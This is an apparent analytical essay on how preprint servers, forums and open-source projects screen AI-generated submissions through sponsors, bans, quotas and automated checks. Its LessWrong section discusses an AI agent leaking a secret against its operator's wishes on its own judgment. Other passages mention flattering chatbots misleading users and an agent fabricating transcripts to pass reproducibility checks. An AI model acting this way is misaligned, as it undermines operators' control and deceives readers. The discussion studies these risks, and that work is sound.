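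One commenter wanted the forum to accept any AI-generated post that was as valuable as a human one, and to name the model as its main author. Raemon, a moderator, replied that a post has to be true and that moderators also have to be able to rely on it without spending much time on it. Raemon guessed that AI content would have to match at least the top half of users' posts, and perhaps the top quarter, before accepting it did more good than harm. Some human posts below the site's preferred standard get in because checking them takes too long. A good sponsor does part of that checking before the moderators see the post.

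Another commenter predicted that within one or two years nobody would be able to tell whether a post was AI-generated. An operator could then avoid the rule by never mentioning the agent. A moderator answered that most contributors have dealt with each other a lot, and that lying about AI use wouldn't work for long. This answer is more convincing for regulars, whom others can question in the comments, than for someone who posts once and disappears.

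### The exception for important secrets

LessWrong makes an exception for an agent that believes, after careful thought, that it has little-known information that would substantially improve humanity's prospects. The exception holds even if someone would prefer to keep the information secret. It is more likely to apply if the agent is the only copy of itself, matches or exceeds what most experts think AI can do, and isn't publicly known to exist. LessWrong asks agents that are unsure to contact a moderator.

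Sponsorship would work badly if a company's unreleased model discovered that the company had hidden the results of a dangerous test. The only people who knew enough to sponsor the model's report might work for the company, and requiring a sponsor would let them block it.

The main weakness is that the agent decides whether it qualifies. It may have reasoned carefully from a false belief, or a user may have given it a forged document. If a model runs 100 million sessions a day and wrongly concludes in one in a million that it has such a secret, it would send 100 mistaken reports a day. An agent with no copies would send far fewer, which may be why the policy favours such agents, though it gives no reason.

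Publishing a true secret can also do harm. For example, an agent might decide that describing a new way to make a pathogen would help people defend against it. LessWrong's moderators could stop this because they read a new user's first submission before it appears, so in practice the exception lets an agent try to persuade them but doesn't guarantee publication. They would still have trouble judging a secret that only the agent could confirm. A report that included documents or a repeatable experiment would deserve much more attention than one that relied on trust in the agent.

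One commenter asked what it means for an agent's existence to be publicly known. If people knew only that OpenAI had a project codenamed "Worldkiller", its agent might be just as likely as a secret one to have something important to report. Another commenter wanted an email address for agents. Companies would probably block websites that encourage agents to leak information, but an email address would be harder to block and more likely to appear in text that an agent reads. Without such a channel, the agents the exception is meant for may be the least able to use it.

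The longest dispute was about the word "humanity". One commenter thought it unfair that an agent could speak up for people but not for animals or other AI systems, and compared this to a forum where children may speak only if it benefits adults. Someone replied that a post needn't benefit everyone, and that people distressed by animal suffering benefit when there is less of it. But this makes an animal's welfare count only because some person cares about it. A defender of the human standard feared that counting every organism equally would mean leaving infections untreated, since the bacteria far outnumber the patient. But commenters on the other side could accept that humans matter much more than bacteria and still count animals directly.

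That answer deals with the bacteria, but a narrow exception is also more practical. A broader one would lead more agents to conclude that they qualify, and moderators would have to read their submissions. An agent with evidence about the treatment of animals or AI systems can usually find a human sponsor who cares about the subject, unless its operator is trying to hide the evidence.

### Promotion to the Alignment Forum

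Members of the AI Alignment Forum sponsor posts that are already public by promoting them from LessWrong. The forum's moderators decide who becomes a member, and members can also post there directly.

The member can read the whole post and the first criticisms of it before deciding. A refusal does little harm, because the post stays on LessWrong. But this works only because LessWrong, the larger site, screens posts first, so members can't promote a newcomer's post that it rejected.

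### Vouch lists in open-source software

Open-source projects publish their code and let outsiders propose changes, which the project's maintainers must then review. AI tools have made it easy to send plausible but worthless changes. In February 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a system that lets a project accept changes only from people its contributors have approved. Willison (2026), in *Vouch*, presents the system as a response to the fact that contributing no longer takes the effort it used to.

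An existing contributor can vouch for a newcomer by commenting on the project-hosting site GitHub or by typing a command. Contributors can also "denounce" a user to block them. Hashimoto lets each project decide who may vouch and on what grounds.

Projects can also combine their lists to see whether a newcomer is already trusted elsewhere, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*. rosslazer's *Show HN* describes one programmer's index, which collects every public list and scores each user, giving more weight to vouches from popular projects. The next planned step is to let projects use this data to approve contributors automatically.

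Shared lists save people with a good record from starting again at every project, but they also spread mistakes. Suppose an impostor applies to 50 projects, each of which has a 2% chance of carelessly approving them. If one approval is enough for all 50 projects, the impostor has a 64% chance of getting into every one. If projects require approvals from two others, the chance falls to 26%, and with three it is about 8%. These figures assume that the projects judge independently. If the second project approves someone because the first one did, requiring two approvals adds almost no protection.

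Hashimoto's own project, the terminal program Ghostty, uses Vouch to keep out AI slop. There appear to be no published figures on how many bad changes it has stopped or good contributors it has discouraged. Maintainers could begin to find out by comparing the share of proposed changes they accepted before and after adopting it.

| Scheme | What the sponsor approves | What the sponsor can lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
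| arXiv endorsement | A person, for one subject area | The right to endorse |
| LessWrong's rule for agents | Each post | Standing on the site, or the account |
| Alignment Forum promotion | A post that is already public | Other members' trust, if they know who promoted it |
| Vouch | A person, for one or more projects | Whatever the project decides |

### How sponsors fail

Some sponsors may sell their approval. There doesn't seem to be a documented sale of an arXiv endorsement, but there is an established market for authorship. Retraction Watch's *Buying a first author slot can cost you* reports advertised prices from $56 to $5,631 for first authorship of a paper. One Indian paper mill charged under $150 and posted more than 1,000 advertisements between March 2022 and July 2024, including some for patents and national awards. An endorsement would probably sell for less than authorship because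 nobody can list it on a CV, but the seller needs only a minute to give one.

arXiv can suspend a dishonest endorser, who might not mind losing a right they only used to make money. Because endorsements are private, colleagues may never find out. The damage can also spread, since endorsed authors can go on to endorse others. At arXiv's current limit of two papers a month, a newcomer in computer science could have three papers that are each at least three months old in about four months. Moderators would have to let all three through, however.

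A sponsor can also vouch sincerely for bad work. In the comments on LessWrong's policy, one user described a "symbiotic" collaboration with AI on consciousness and enlightenment, and asked how to publish the results. Another replied that a flattering chatbot had probably convinced the user of a great insight that wasn't there. The user answered that they talked to all the models, not just one. Someone in this position may have spent weeks on the work and vouch for it without reservation, but if the AI persuaded them, their confidence adds little evidence that the work is good. Ginsparg told Singh about a similar case, in which a man spent three weeks certain that he had discovered a new branch of mathematics.

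Requiring substantial effort doesn't prevent this and may make it more likely, because people get attached to work they have spent weeks on. A second sponsor who hadn't talked to the AI would be a better safeguard.

Whether one sponsor can admit a thousand agents depends on what the sponsor approves. On LessWrong, the sponsor has to vouch for each post. arXiv lets endorsers approve only people who submit their own work, and it doesn't accept agents as authors, so an agent's papers count towards the limit of the person who signs them. When a contributor vouches for a programmer, the vouch covers everything that account later submits. The programmer could earn trust with careful work and then let agents write everything, and the contributor would have had no way to know.

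### Able outsiders

Sponsorship is hardest on people who do good work but know nobody in the field. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that before arXiv, research institutes mailed their new preprints to friends, and Harvard sent a single copy to places such as Princeton and Berkeley but none to many other universities. arXiv let everyone read preprints, but its endorsement system makes personal connections important again for authors who want to post them.

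arXiv suggests that outsiders email the authors of related papers, but considers it inappropriate to contact many at once. If each email has a 5% chance of success, an outsider who writes to ten people has a 40% chance of finding an endorser. An author whose paper challenges most of the field would presumably do worse. People without an endorsement can still post papers on their own websites or submit them to journals, though far fewer researchers will look at a personal website.

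*Open Letter* (2026), by an independent researcher, argues that the requirement unfairly disadvantages some groups. According to the letter, the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". LessWrong's moderators give a similar answer to people who want to use LLMs because of ADHD or because English is their second language, explaining that the reason for using an LLM doesn't improve the text and that checking each request would take too long. Only the argument about time applies to arXiv, because moderators can infer little about a particular paper from its author's lack of an acquaintance in the field.

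### Limits, penalties and trial periods

A venue could allow each sponsor, say, three newcomers a year. A dishonest sponsor could sell only three endorsements a year instead of hundreds, and an honest one would have a reason to choose carefully. But most sponsors would use their places on their own students. To leave more room for strangers, a venue could return a place to the sponsor once a newcomer had posted two acceptable papers. The limit would then mainly restrict sponsors whose newcomers did badly.

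Shared penalties make sponsors more careful, but they can easily be too harsh. In the example above, a sponsor who could lose 20 hours of work approved anyone with less than a 25% chance of submitting something bad. If the penalty is 200 hours, the limit falls to 2.5%, and a sponsor can almost never be that sure of a stranger, however good the stranger's work is. Losing the right to endorse for a year is a more sensible penalty than a ban on the sponsor's own papers. The penalty should also depend on what the sponsor could have noticed. An arXiv endorser who approves a paper unrelated to the field has been careless, but one who misses invented data has not, because arXiv doesn't ask endorsers to check for it.

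A trial period lets newcomers in without a sponsor but restricts them until they have a record. *Open Letter* proposes a provisional route of this kind for arXiv, with decisions made by arXiv's own staff or moderators. LessWrong's limits on new users already work similarly. Of the remedies, a trial period is the fairest to outsiders, but it returns the work of screening to the venue, whose moderators may have to read many bad papers to find a good one.

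arXiv could reduce that cost by giving unsponsored authors a short supervised exam on their own paper, like the one Payan and colleagues tested in Pittsburgh. Outsiders could take it without knowing anybody, and moderators would read only the papers of those who passed. The exam wrongly failed about a fifth of genuine authors, which would be unacceptable as a condition for everyone but is more tolerable for people who would otherwise have no way in and could still look for an endorser.

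arXiv's endorsements, LessWrong's rule for agents and Vouch are all in use, but none of them seems to have had a published evaluation. The provisional route for arXiv is only a proposal. A small trial could test both endorsement and its alternative. arXiv could let a random sample of unendorsed newcomers submit, mix their papers with those of endorsed newcomers, and have moderators judge them without knowing which were which. If moderators accepted 60% of the endorsed papers and 10% of the others, the endorsers would be saving them a great deal of work. If they accepted 60% and 50%, arXiv would be turning away many good authors for very little benefit.

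## Moderation: bans, quotas and prior review

Endorsers judge authors before they submit, and moderators then judge the papers themselves. arXiv has about 300 volunteer moderators, according to *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026). Spread evenly, the submissions of September 2026 come to four or five per moderator per day. The load can be heavier in practice because volunteers don't work every day and submissions in artificial intelligence have grown much faster than the rest. Moderators mostly skim abstracts, but a doubtful paper takes far longer than a clear one. In a statement that Gault quotes, Dietterich said that careful authors' papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

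Venues have responded with several kinds of rule. They differ in how much a moderator has to find out before applying them.

| What the rule acts on | Example | What the venue has to establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kind of paper | arXiv's rule on computer-science reviews and position papers | Whether the paper is one of these, and whether a journal or conference has accepted it |
| Evidence of carelessness | arXiv's one-year ban | That the authors didn't check an LLM's output |
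| Number of submissions | arXiv's limit of two a month | How many papers the author has sent |
| Topic | SocArXiv's pause on papers about AI | What the paper is about |
| Use of AI | SocArXiv's policy of March 2026 | How the author produced the paper |

Software can count submissions, but the count is weak evidence about any one paper. Establishing how an author produced a paper is harder than counting submissions.

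### Prior review for surveys and opinions

Since October 2025, arXiv's computer-science section has accepted review articles (surveys of earlier work) and position papers (arguments for a view) only if they have already passed peer review at a journal or conference. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced the change. Authors have to include proof of acceptance, and arXiv will probably reject papers without it, The Decoder reported.

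arXiv's reason was that such papers used to be rare and good, and had become some of the easiest for an LLM to produce. A survey needs no experiment and no proof, only a pile of abstracts to summarise. Many of those arriving were little more than annotated bibliographies. arXiv also pointed out that it had never officially accepted either type, and that moderators had let them in at their own discretion. It presented the rule as the end of an exception.

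A paper's type is a crude guide to its quality. Suppose the researcher who tested whether a chatbot abandons correct answers also spends several months writing an essay, unaided, arguing that chatbots should defend their answers more firmly. The essay needs prior review but the study doesn't, even if an LLM drafted the study and the 31% in its abstract comes from the wrong run. An author can also avoid prior review of a survey by adding a small experiment so that it counts as a research paper, and an agent can run such an experiment in an afternoon.

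arXiv's defence is that it can't do in-depth checks itself, so it has to rely on someone else's. A moderator can usually recognise a survey from its abstract, which is much quicker than deciding whether the survey is any good. That is a fair reason for a volunteer service, but the checking doesn't disappear. A moderator who would have spent a few minutes on the paper now passes it to referees who may spend several hours each. The extra work is small only if most of these papers were going to a journal anyway.

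The rule also delays surveys in fields where they can be out of date within months, and it makes arXiv depend on other venues' AI rules. arXiv allows authors to write with an LLM if they disclose it, but *JAMA* doesn't let AI draft opinion articles, and NeurIPS required people to write the text of its 2026 position papers themselves. An AI-drafted position paper that arXiv might have accepted therefore has fewer ways to qualify.

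Other repositories can take some of the papers arXiv rejects. The Stanford Digital Repository has advertised itself to Stanford authors for this purpose and gives each preprint a permanent identifier, but independent researchers would need another option.

arXiv doesn't seem to have published how many papers the rule has kept out. Total submissions went on rising, and passed 30,000 in a month for the first time in March 2026. That is no evidence that the rule failed, because it covers two kinds of paper in one section.

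### A year's ban for unchecked output

In May 2026 Dietterich, as chair of arXiv's computer-science section, announced that authors will lose the right to submit for a year if their paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they submitted LLM output without checking it, 404 Media reported. FlowingData (2026) summed up the policy as a ban on slop that still allows AI use.

Dietterich gave two kinds of evidence: a reference to a work that doesn't exist, and a remark the LLM addressed to its user, such as an offer to revise the summary or a note that the numbers in a table are illustrative and the author should replace them with real ones.

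Some accounts make the rule sound much broader. According to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), arXiv will impose the ban for LLM-written errors or biased or misleading content. Dietterich's post holds authors responsible for these, but reserves the ban for proof that they didn't check. If the table in the chatbot paper still has a note asking for the real numbers, its authors face a ban. Taking the 31% below it from the wrong run would be a serious error, but it wouldn't prove that they hadn't checked, because a person copying from a spreadsheet could make the same mistake.

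arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm, and readers can file complaints about papers that are already online, according to CERN Courier. A moderator then has to document the problem and the section chair has to confirm it before arXiv imposes the penalty. Authors can appeal. Dietterich described these steps to 404 Media, as quoted by techyes.

Dietterich's justification was that if the authors didn't check the LLM's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". Taken literally, this is too strong. If the hobbyist whose agent proved a small theorem overnight includes a machine-checked proof and one invented reference, the proof is still correct. But moderators can't check most papers this way, so they rely on authors to check their own work, and an invented reference is good evidence that the author didn't.

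#### After the year is over

arXiv has described what follows the ban in two ways. In Dietterich's announcement, every later paper by the author must first be accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue, with no end date. Two months later Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that authors can ask for reinstatement after the year. In a number of cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, arXiv will then want peer-reviewed work from them, and after three such papers it typically lifts the restriction.

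The two versions penalize authors very differently. A paper that must pass peer review before going on arXiv is no longer a preprint, so under the first version, one careless reference list could stop a doctoral student from posting preprints for an entire career. Under the second, a student who finishes two papers a year would need about a year and a half to write the three papers, plus refereeing time. Some students would not have to do even that. Sigurðsson's version is later and more proportionate, but authors need to know which version applies before they decide whether to appeal.

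#### Co-authors

Joint responsibility makes the ban harsher for small groups than for large ones. If one of five authors pastes in an unchecked bibliography, all five may be suspended, but arXiv won't suspend a collaboration of thousands because one member did the same. It leaves the collaboration to identify and punish the person who posted without clearance, though it will watch that person's later submissions and may suspend the person too. Sigurðsson said this had happened several times, and that complete outsiders had also submitted papers in a collaboration's name.

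Some exception is necessary, because suspending thousands of physicists for one person's mistake would be absurd. Four innocent co-authors on a small paper have a similar complaint, but they could have read the reference list. Checking thirty references takes an hour or two, and the threat to their own access gives them a reason to do it. Checking 200 references is a lot to ask of a statistician who contributed one table.

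#### Whether arXiv can enforce it

Some scholars thought a one-year ban was too harsh for a first offence. Anna Abalkina, who studies research fraud, welcomed the ban because research has plenty of rules and few ways to enforce them. Abalkina thinks it is aimed mainly at paper mills, and that the right to appeal protects legitimate authors.

Reese Richardson, who also works on research integrity, doubted that arXiv could apply the ban widely. Richardson pointed to a study, co-written by Ginsparg, that found nearly 150,000 hallucinated references in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025. That finding implies that thousands of papers with such references will appear on arXiv every year, and staff would have to judge each case and answer the appeals. Richardson argued that authors will have little reason to stop if arXiv acts on only a few cases.

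Some invented figures illustrate the scale. If there are 5,000 such papers a year and each takes a moderator, a section chair and the appeal staff two hours in total, handling them all takes 10,000 hours, or more than five full-time jobs. If arXiv pursues one in twenty, it needs only 500 hours. In the earlier example, a one-in-twenty chance of a penalty equal to 200 hours of work was enough to deter the weak author. A working computer scientist could easily lose that much work from a year without arXiv, so Richardson's conclusion doesn't follow for people with a career in the field.

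The argument is more convincing for paper mills. A mill's papers carry its customers' names, and a customer who needed a single publication for a promotion may not care about losing access to arXiv afterwards. The mill can carry on with the next customer. arXiv also can't fairly punish people whom a mill has listed without their consent. Sigurðsson calls adding an author without their knowledge major misconduct, which arXiv would generally report to the institutions concerned.

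The evidence that triggers a ban is also easy to remove. A system that takes every reference from a bibliographic database, like the one Nguyen and Bagci built, can't invent any. A short script can search a paper for remarks the AI addressed to its user. As writing tools add such checks, fewer papers will contain incontrovertible evidence, including papers whose authors never read them. The rule would still have spared readers from looking for works that don't exist, but arXiv would need another way to tell that nobody had read a paper.

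### Two submissions a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month across all subjects. Submitters may also have only three papers active at once, a limit that dates from 2024 (theHigherGeometer, 2026). Rejected papers count towards the monthly limit, but papers that a co-author submits don't (theHigherGeometer, 2026). Papers that the author withdraws before arXiv announces them don't count either. telescoper (2026) wondered whether new versions of old papers count. arXiv limits those separately, to one per week after the fifth version.

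Boboris says that moderators used to deal with prolific submitters individually. There was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators could easily notice the few people far above it. AI has made that limit hard to define. arXiv calls the new rule a "stopgap" while it improves its tools and works out what to expect from authors who use AI. Several journals and conferences now have similar caps, according to Cutts.

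#### What October's record shows

Times Higher Education put October's record at 42,152 papers, which is 4.4% above September's total. Because October is a day longer, the number of papers per day rose by only 1%. But the two months had the same number of weekdays, so the true growth is probably between these figures. Submissions had doubled over the previous two years, which is about 3% a month, so October's growth looks much like that of a month without a cap.

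A cap could still have had some effect. It only restricts people who would have submitted more than two papers. Suppose that without it, 30,000 people would have submitted one paper each, 2,500 people two and 1,000 people five, for a total of 40,000. The cap would block three papers from each person in the last group, or 3,000 in all, which is 7.5% of the total. If co-authors submitted half of these instead, the reduction would be under 4%, and ordinary month-to-month growth could easily hide it.

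The total is also a poor measure of whether arXiv is sharing moderators' time more fairly, which is its goal. Better measures would be whether papers by occasional submitters now wait less and whether prolific submitters account for a smaller share of rejections. arXiv could publish both figures. One month is also a short period to judge by, because some authors had probably finished papers before they heard about the rule.

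#### The case against the cap

Avasthi objects that the cap punishes the wrong people. If a small share of authors causes the trouble, as Dietterich says, arXiv should restrict those authors. The cap also affects a lab that finishes three papers after two years of work, a student posting thesis chapters and anyone with a conference deadline. A paper mill can rotate submitters. telescoper expects large collaborations to do the same, and arXiv advises co-authors to coordinate who submits.

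The quota usually delays the lab very little. It can post two papers on 28 October and the third on 1 November, or have another author submit the third straight away. A student with five chapters and no co-authors has to wait until the third month to post the last one. In a fast-moving field, someone could lose credit for being first because of the wait, but few people have three urgent papers at once and nobody else to submit one.

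Rotating between accounts is a more serious problem, because someone with ten accounts can still submit twenty papers a month. But most new submitters have needed an endorsement since January, which makes new accounts harder to get, so the monthly limit and the endorsement rule work better together than separately.

Avasthi's preferred alternative, restricting only the offenders, is close to what arXiv did before. It requires someone to identify the offenders, justify the decision and deal with complaints, and arXiv is short of moderators' time. A uniform cap avoids this work. As a compromise, arXiv could start everyone at two papers and raise the limit for authors whose recent submissions went through without trouble. It already warns authors to expect closer scrutiny after it has declined their papers, so it must keep some record of who they are.

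The most debatable part of arXiv's rule is that rejected papers count toward an author's limit of two. arXiv replies that moderators spend time on rejected papers too. If rejections didn't count, someone could send fifty bad papers a month until two got through. But moderators make mistakes, and an author who loses one of two allowed submissions to a hasty judgement will be more reluctant to submit an unusual paper next time. arXiv could restore the lost submission when an author wins an appeal.

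arXiv could also charge for extra papers. If each submission after the second cost $50, the lab could post its third paper immediately, while someone with fifty papers would pay $2,400. Unlike a quota, a fee would raise money for staff. But like a journal's submission fee, it would be hardest on authors without grants. Authors who had paid would also expect a reason when arXiv rejected their paper.

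#### Whether slower publication is better

Avasthi and arXiv also disagree about what people should publish. arXiv complains of thin papers and asks for complete, polished work. Avasthi thinks a single figure with its data, a negative result or a failed analysis can help another laboratory months before a finished paper would appear. AI-assisted research will produce many more such fragments, and the people who work fastest will reach the cap first.

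Cutts, by contrast, argues that publishing more isn't the same as making progress, and compares the cap to a pen-pal app that delays letters. Because of the delay, Cutts thought harder about each letter and received fewer.

The analogy supports a quota only for authors who have to choose between papers. A quota gives someone who writes one paper a year no new reason to improve it. Delay can also harm research. Fortnow reported that simpler proofs followed the AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days, and advised readers to start with one of them. The quota would not have held up these proofs, because each needed only one submission, but a general delay on all papers would have.

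Avasthi is probably right that fragments are valuable. But a moderator needs almost as long to check ten fragments as ten papers, even if the fragments together contain no more than one paper's worth of material. A repository that checks each submission by hand is therefore a bad place for them. Authors could instead post them somewhere with no human check or attach them to a paper they have already posted.

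### Closing a subject

SocArXiv's pause on AI topics, which began in November 2025, was cruder than any of arXiv's rules. It covered papers that tested or proposed AI models or theorised about the future of AI. SocArXiv made exceptions for papers that a peer-reviewed journal had accepted and, case by case, for empirical social science, such as a study of how AI affects workers in an organisation. Authors could appeal by email if the pause excluded their empirical paper.

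The rule let moderators reject most such papers without reading far. Cohen adds that the pause gave SocArXiv time to write a policy and encouraged people with AI papers to go elsewhere. Around the same time, SocArXiv stopped taking most arts and humanities papers and sent their authors to a humanities archive, because much of the junk was in religion, philosophy and language studies and none of its moderators worked in those fields. It also began to require a public ORCID, a free identifier for researchers, with a name matching the one on the paper. Anyone can create an ORCID, so the requirement mostly adds a step for people who submit under invented names.

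Near the end of the pause, SocArXiv was accepting new papers 37% faster than in 2025, with 355 accepted in the 30 days to 16 February 2026. This could mean that moderators had more time for good papers, or that more people were submitting on other topics. It's impossible to tell which without figures for rejections or for the time each paper took.

Excluding a topic is unfair to people who do serious work on it, which is tolerable for three months but would be hard to justify for three years. According to Cutts, the Center for Open Science went further in August 2025 and indefinitely paused all submissions to its general server, OSF Preprints.

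### Rules about the use of AI

When the pause ended, SocArXiv replaced it with rules about how authors use AI. *AI Policy* (2026) lists what is acceptable and what isn't:

| Acceptable if disclosed | Unacceptable |
| --- | --- |
| Translation, though moderators may ask for the original | LLM text used verbatim |
| Copy-editing, formatting and dictation | Whole papers with no human part beyond prompts |
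| Literature searches and ideas for original research, if a person supervises thoroughly | LLMs as co-authors, or "interviewed" as if they were people |
| Machine-assisted analysis of content or data | Invented data about human subjects, including simulated samples |

SocArXiv can reject a paper if its author's disclosure is missing or implausible. It bans authors for fraud, plagiarism, misrepresentation, abuse or repeated violations.

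While drafting these rules, SocArXiv had to decide what to do with a paper that was dull and unoriginal, but whose statistics looked competent and whose references appeared to be real. A few years earlier, SocArXiv would have accepted it. At the end of the paper, the author reported that AI tools had written the code, searched the literature, advised on statistics and drafted almost all of the text. The author had shared the code, and claimed to have chosen the question, theory and variables, interpreted the results and checked every citation. SocArXiv's director thought that using AI for only the code, the literature search or the statistical advice would probably have been fine, but hesitated over all three combined with an AI-written first draft.

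Under the March policy, this paper is unacceptable because an LLM wrote its text. Rejecting a dull paper matters little, but the same rule would exclude an excellent one made in the same way. The rule also favours authors who lie. This author told SocArXiv everything it needed to reject the paper, while an author who claimed that the AI only corrected the grammar might have got in. The threat of a ban for misrepresentation reduces that advantage only if moderators can detect the lie.

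The categories don't always settle a case either. Suppose the chatbot researcher used an LLM to analyse the transcripts and submits the study to SocArXiv. The policy allows machine-assisted analysis but excludes assessments of AI programs that LLMs carry out, and this study assesses a chatbot. A moderator might also mistake asking the chatbot 500 questions for interviewing it as if it were a person. The English translation is easier to defend because the researcher can send the Portuguese original, which is better evidence than any statement about how the translation was made.

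#### Judging without a detector

SocArXiv leaves these decisions to human moderators, who look for warning signs such as grand theories with fanciful equations, long discussions of methods with no results, untestable claims, and many short sections with bullet points. They can put a doubtful paper on hold and move on to those that look more human. Cohen insists on human judgement, refuses to enter an "arms race" with automated systems, and does not promise perfect consistency.

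Most of the signs are flaws no matter who wrote the paper. For example, a paper that discusses its data at length but never reports a result isn't useful. Short sections and bullet points are exceptions, because many careful people write that way. LessWrong's moderators had also judged posts by their style, and later admitted that they had enforced this rule inconsistently. SocArXiv expects LLMs to learn its rules from their training data and produce papers that follow them. LLMs can change a paper's layout much more easily than they can supply missing results, so the layout signs will probably stop working first.

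One argument favours much less moderation. While the policy was still under discussion, SocArXiv's director pointed out that most people reach the site through a link to a particular paper or author, so bad papers elsewhere on the site don't affect them. If accepting a bad paper takes less time than rejecting it, accepting it may be more practical. This is persuasive for an archive that people use like a library catalogue, but it fails where readers browse lists of new papers, because each bad paper takes up some of their time. The director also worried that AI systems would learn from SocArXiv's papers and produce more bad ones.

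Other servers have begun to copy the policy. engrXiv's *AI Policy*, for engineering papers, repeats most of it word for word and adds a rule against papers that are strictly about AI and have little connection to engineering. Authors benefit when servers share the same rules. But engrXiv also copied the ambiguous exclusion of AI assessments, which could affect many more papers in engineering, where people often use software to test software.

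#### Comments and conference papers

Hacker News, a site where programmers discuss technology, bans AI-generated comments. A ban is easier to defend for comments than for papers. Almost anyone can write a comment unaided, and people reply because they want to talk to the person who posted it. The translated chatbot study, by contrast, reports a finding that readers may want no matter who wrote the English. The ban is hardest on people who struggle to write in English, but readers forgive clumsy grammar more easily in a comment than in a paper.

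Conferences have fixed deadlines and a body of organisers, so they can investigate more cases than a preprint server can. When NeurIPS enforced its rule against AI-written position papers, nearly a third of the 969 submissions led to a rejection or an inquiry. arXiv receives more than 969 papers on an average day and could not ask hundreds of authors for early drafts each day.

The main NeurIPS track has no such rule and allows any tool as long as people take responsibility for the paper. The difference makes some sense, because a position paper is mostly argument, and readers want to know whether someone holds the view. In an experimental paper, they care more about whether the experiment was sound.

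ICLR has rejected some submissions without full review when none of their authors was on its programme committee. This puts pressure on groups that submit papers without helping to review them. The practice applies whether or not the authors used AI, so nobody has to run a detector or interpret a disclosure. But a newcomer may have no co-author whom the conference would accept as a reviewer. Endorsement causes the same problem on arXiv.

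### Screening by machine

Avasthi thinks that better tools should have come instead of the cap. Avasthi would have software test whether a paper's methods support its claims, whether its statistics can be recomputed from the deposited data and whether its figures match that data. Papers linked to data, code and records of the work would go through quickly, and those without would wait for a closer look. (Avasthi wrote this with Claude, which organised a spoken rant into a draft that Avasthi then revised, and said so at the top.)

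These tests differ in how much a moderator can rely on them. If a program reports that a reference doesn't exist or that a percentage doesn't match the data, a person can confirm it in a minute. If an AI reviewer reports that the methods don't support the claims, a person has to read the paper to check. In the experiment with a journal founded by AI agents, the referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts and 10 of 16 corrected ones. If a third of submissions were flawed, a moderator would learn almost nothing from such a flag, because it would raise the chance that a paper was flawed only from 33% to about 35%. The sample was small, and better models with access to the data may do much better.

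Even the more reliable tests can miss invented work. An AI agent could make up 500 chatbot transcripts and write code to analyse them. Rerunning the code would reproduce the paper's 31% figure exactly, so the paper would qualify for Avasthi's fast route. But an honest pure mathematician with no data to deposit would have to wait, unless arXiv also accepted formal proofs as evidence.

arXiv already uses software that holds suspicious papers for a person to look at. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that rejections have risen and that the number of papers on hold, whether software or a moderator flagged them, has risen faster. Many of these papers end in rejection, so the flags aren't useless. But each one needs a decision from staff or moderators, and Sigurðsson called the increase a major strain on both. Screening saves time only if it can settle some cases without a person, or make the decision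 much faster.

Authors can also use a screening tool before they submit. This is welcome if the tool checks references, because authors will correct the wrong ones. But if it gives an overall verdict, they can keep rewriting the paper until the verdict changes. The referees in the agents' journal passed 5 of the 16 flawed drafts. If each version of a flawed paper independently had that chance of passing, an author with four versions would have a 78% chance of getting at least one through. arXiv's cap discourages submitting all four there, because rejected papers count toward it, but it doesn't prevent an author from testing them privately on a similar model.

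A secret tool would be harder to practise against, but authors could never learn why it had flagged a paper, and honest authors would find it difficult to appeal. It would not stay effective for long either. Sigurðsson said that arXiv has plenty of possible tools, but that they have a "short useful lifetime" because AI systems improve and users react to what arXiv does. Testing and deploying each tool takes work that may be wasted a few months later. arXiv would do best to start with tests that remain useful when every author knows about them, such as whether the references exist and the numbers match the data.

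## Effects on alignment research

Alignment research is probably more exposed to AI-written text than most fields. Many alignment researchers write essays about how a future AI system might behave, and software that checks references and recomputes numbers can verify little in them. Researchers post these essays on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum without prior peer review. LessWrong also welcomes newcomers without credentials, and some of them have built reputations there.

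Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* why so many claims in the field are hard to check. Researchers can improve a model's coding by training it and measuring it on a benchmark repeatedly, but they can't safely test a powerful model by giving it the chance to cause serious harm. They therefore measure something else, such as honesty on a test, and then argue about what the result implies. Experts can disagree about such arguments, and sometimes they all make the same mistake, as physicists did when they believed in the aether, a supposed medium for light, until experiments and relativity made them give it up. A similar mistake about whether a powerful AI is safe could lead a company to deploy it before anyone found the error.

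Alignment researchers and philosophers have much the same trouble checking claims, but chatbots seem to send more new authors to alignment research. In 2025 a LessWrong user spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to post a discovery about AI, and all of them suggested LessWrong.

### What LessWrong rejects

LessWrong moderator Raemon wrote in *Raemon's Shortform* in July 2025 that roughly 10 to 20 new users a day were describing how they had discovered an "emergent" or "recursive" process while talking to an LLM. Another moderator's table put the average nearer 8 a day, up from less than 1 before. This slightly confused Raemon, because the moderators usually had about 30 new users to process each morning and seemed to reject more than half of them for slop. Raemon's figure and the table may count different groups of users.

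About eight months later, Raemon reported fewer of these "awakenings" and more posts that looked like real research. A typical author had spent months with ChatGPT on machine-learning experiments, such as removing parts of a model to see what changed. The author admitted to not being an expert but didn't explain why the experiment was interesting. The moderators disagreed about whether a couple of these posts were legitimate.

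In a debate over the site's rules, a moderator estimated that the site received about a dozen obviously AI-written posts a day. A critic had searched the page of rejected posts and found only about 12 in six months that moderators had rejected by hand under the LLM rule. The site accepted 507 posts in February 2026 alone. Both the moderator's and the critic's counts could be right, because software made most of the rejections under that rule. If a dozen a day was typical, the site received about 336 obviously AI-written posts in February, or about two for every three posts it accepted. There seem to be no public figures for autumn 2026.

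### Newcomers misled by chatbots

Many of these authors sincerely believe they have found something. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) lists the usual signs that such a belief is mistaken. The author has never published peer-reviewed research in the area, and their confirmation of the breakthrough comes from a long conversation with an LLM. The LLM's replies may even have presented the author's doubts as evidence that the idea is valid.

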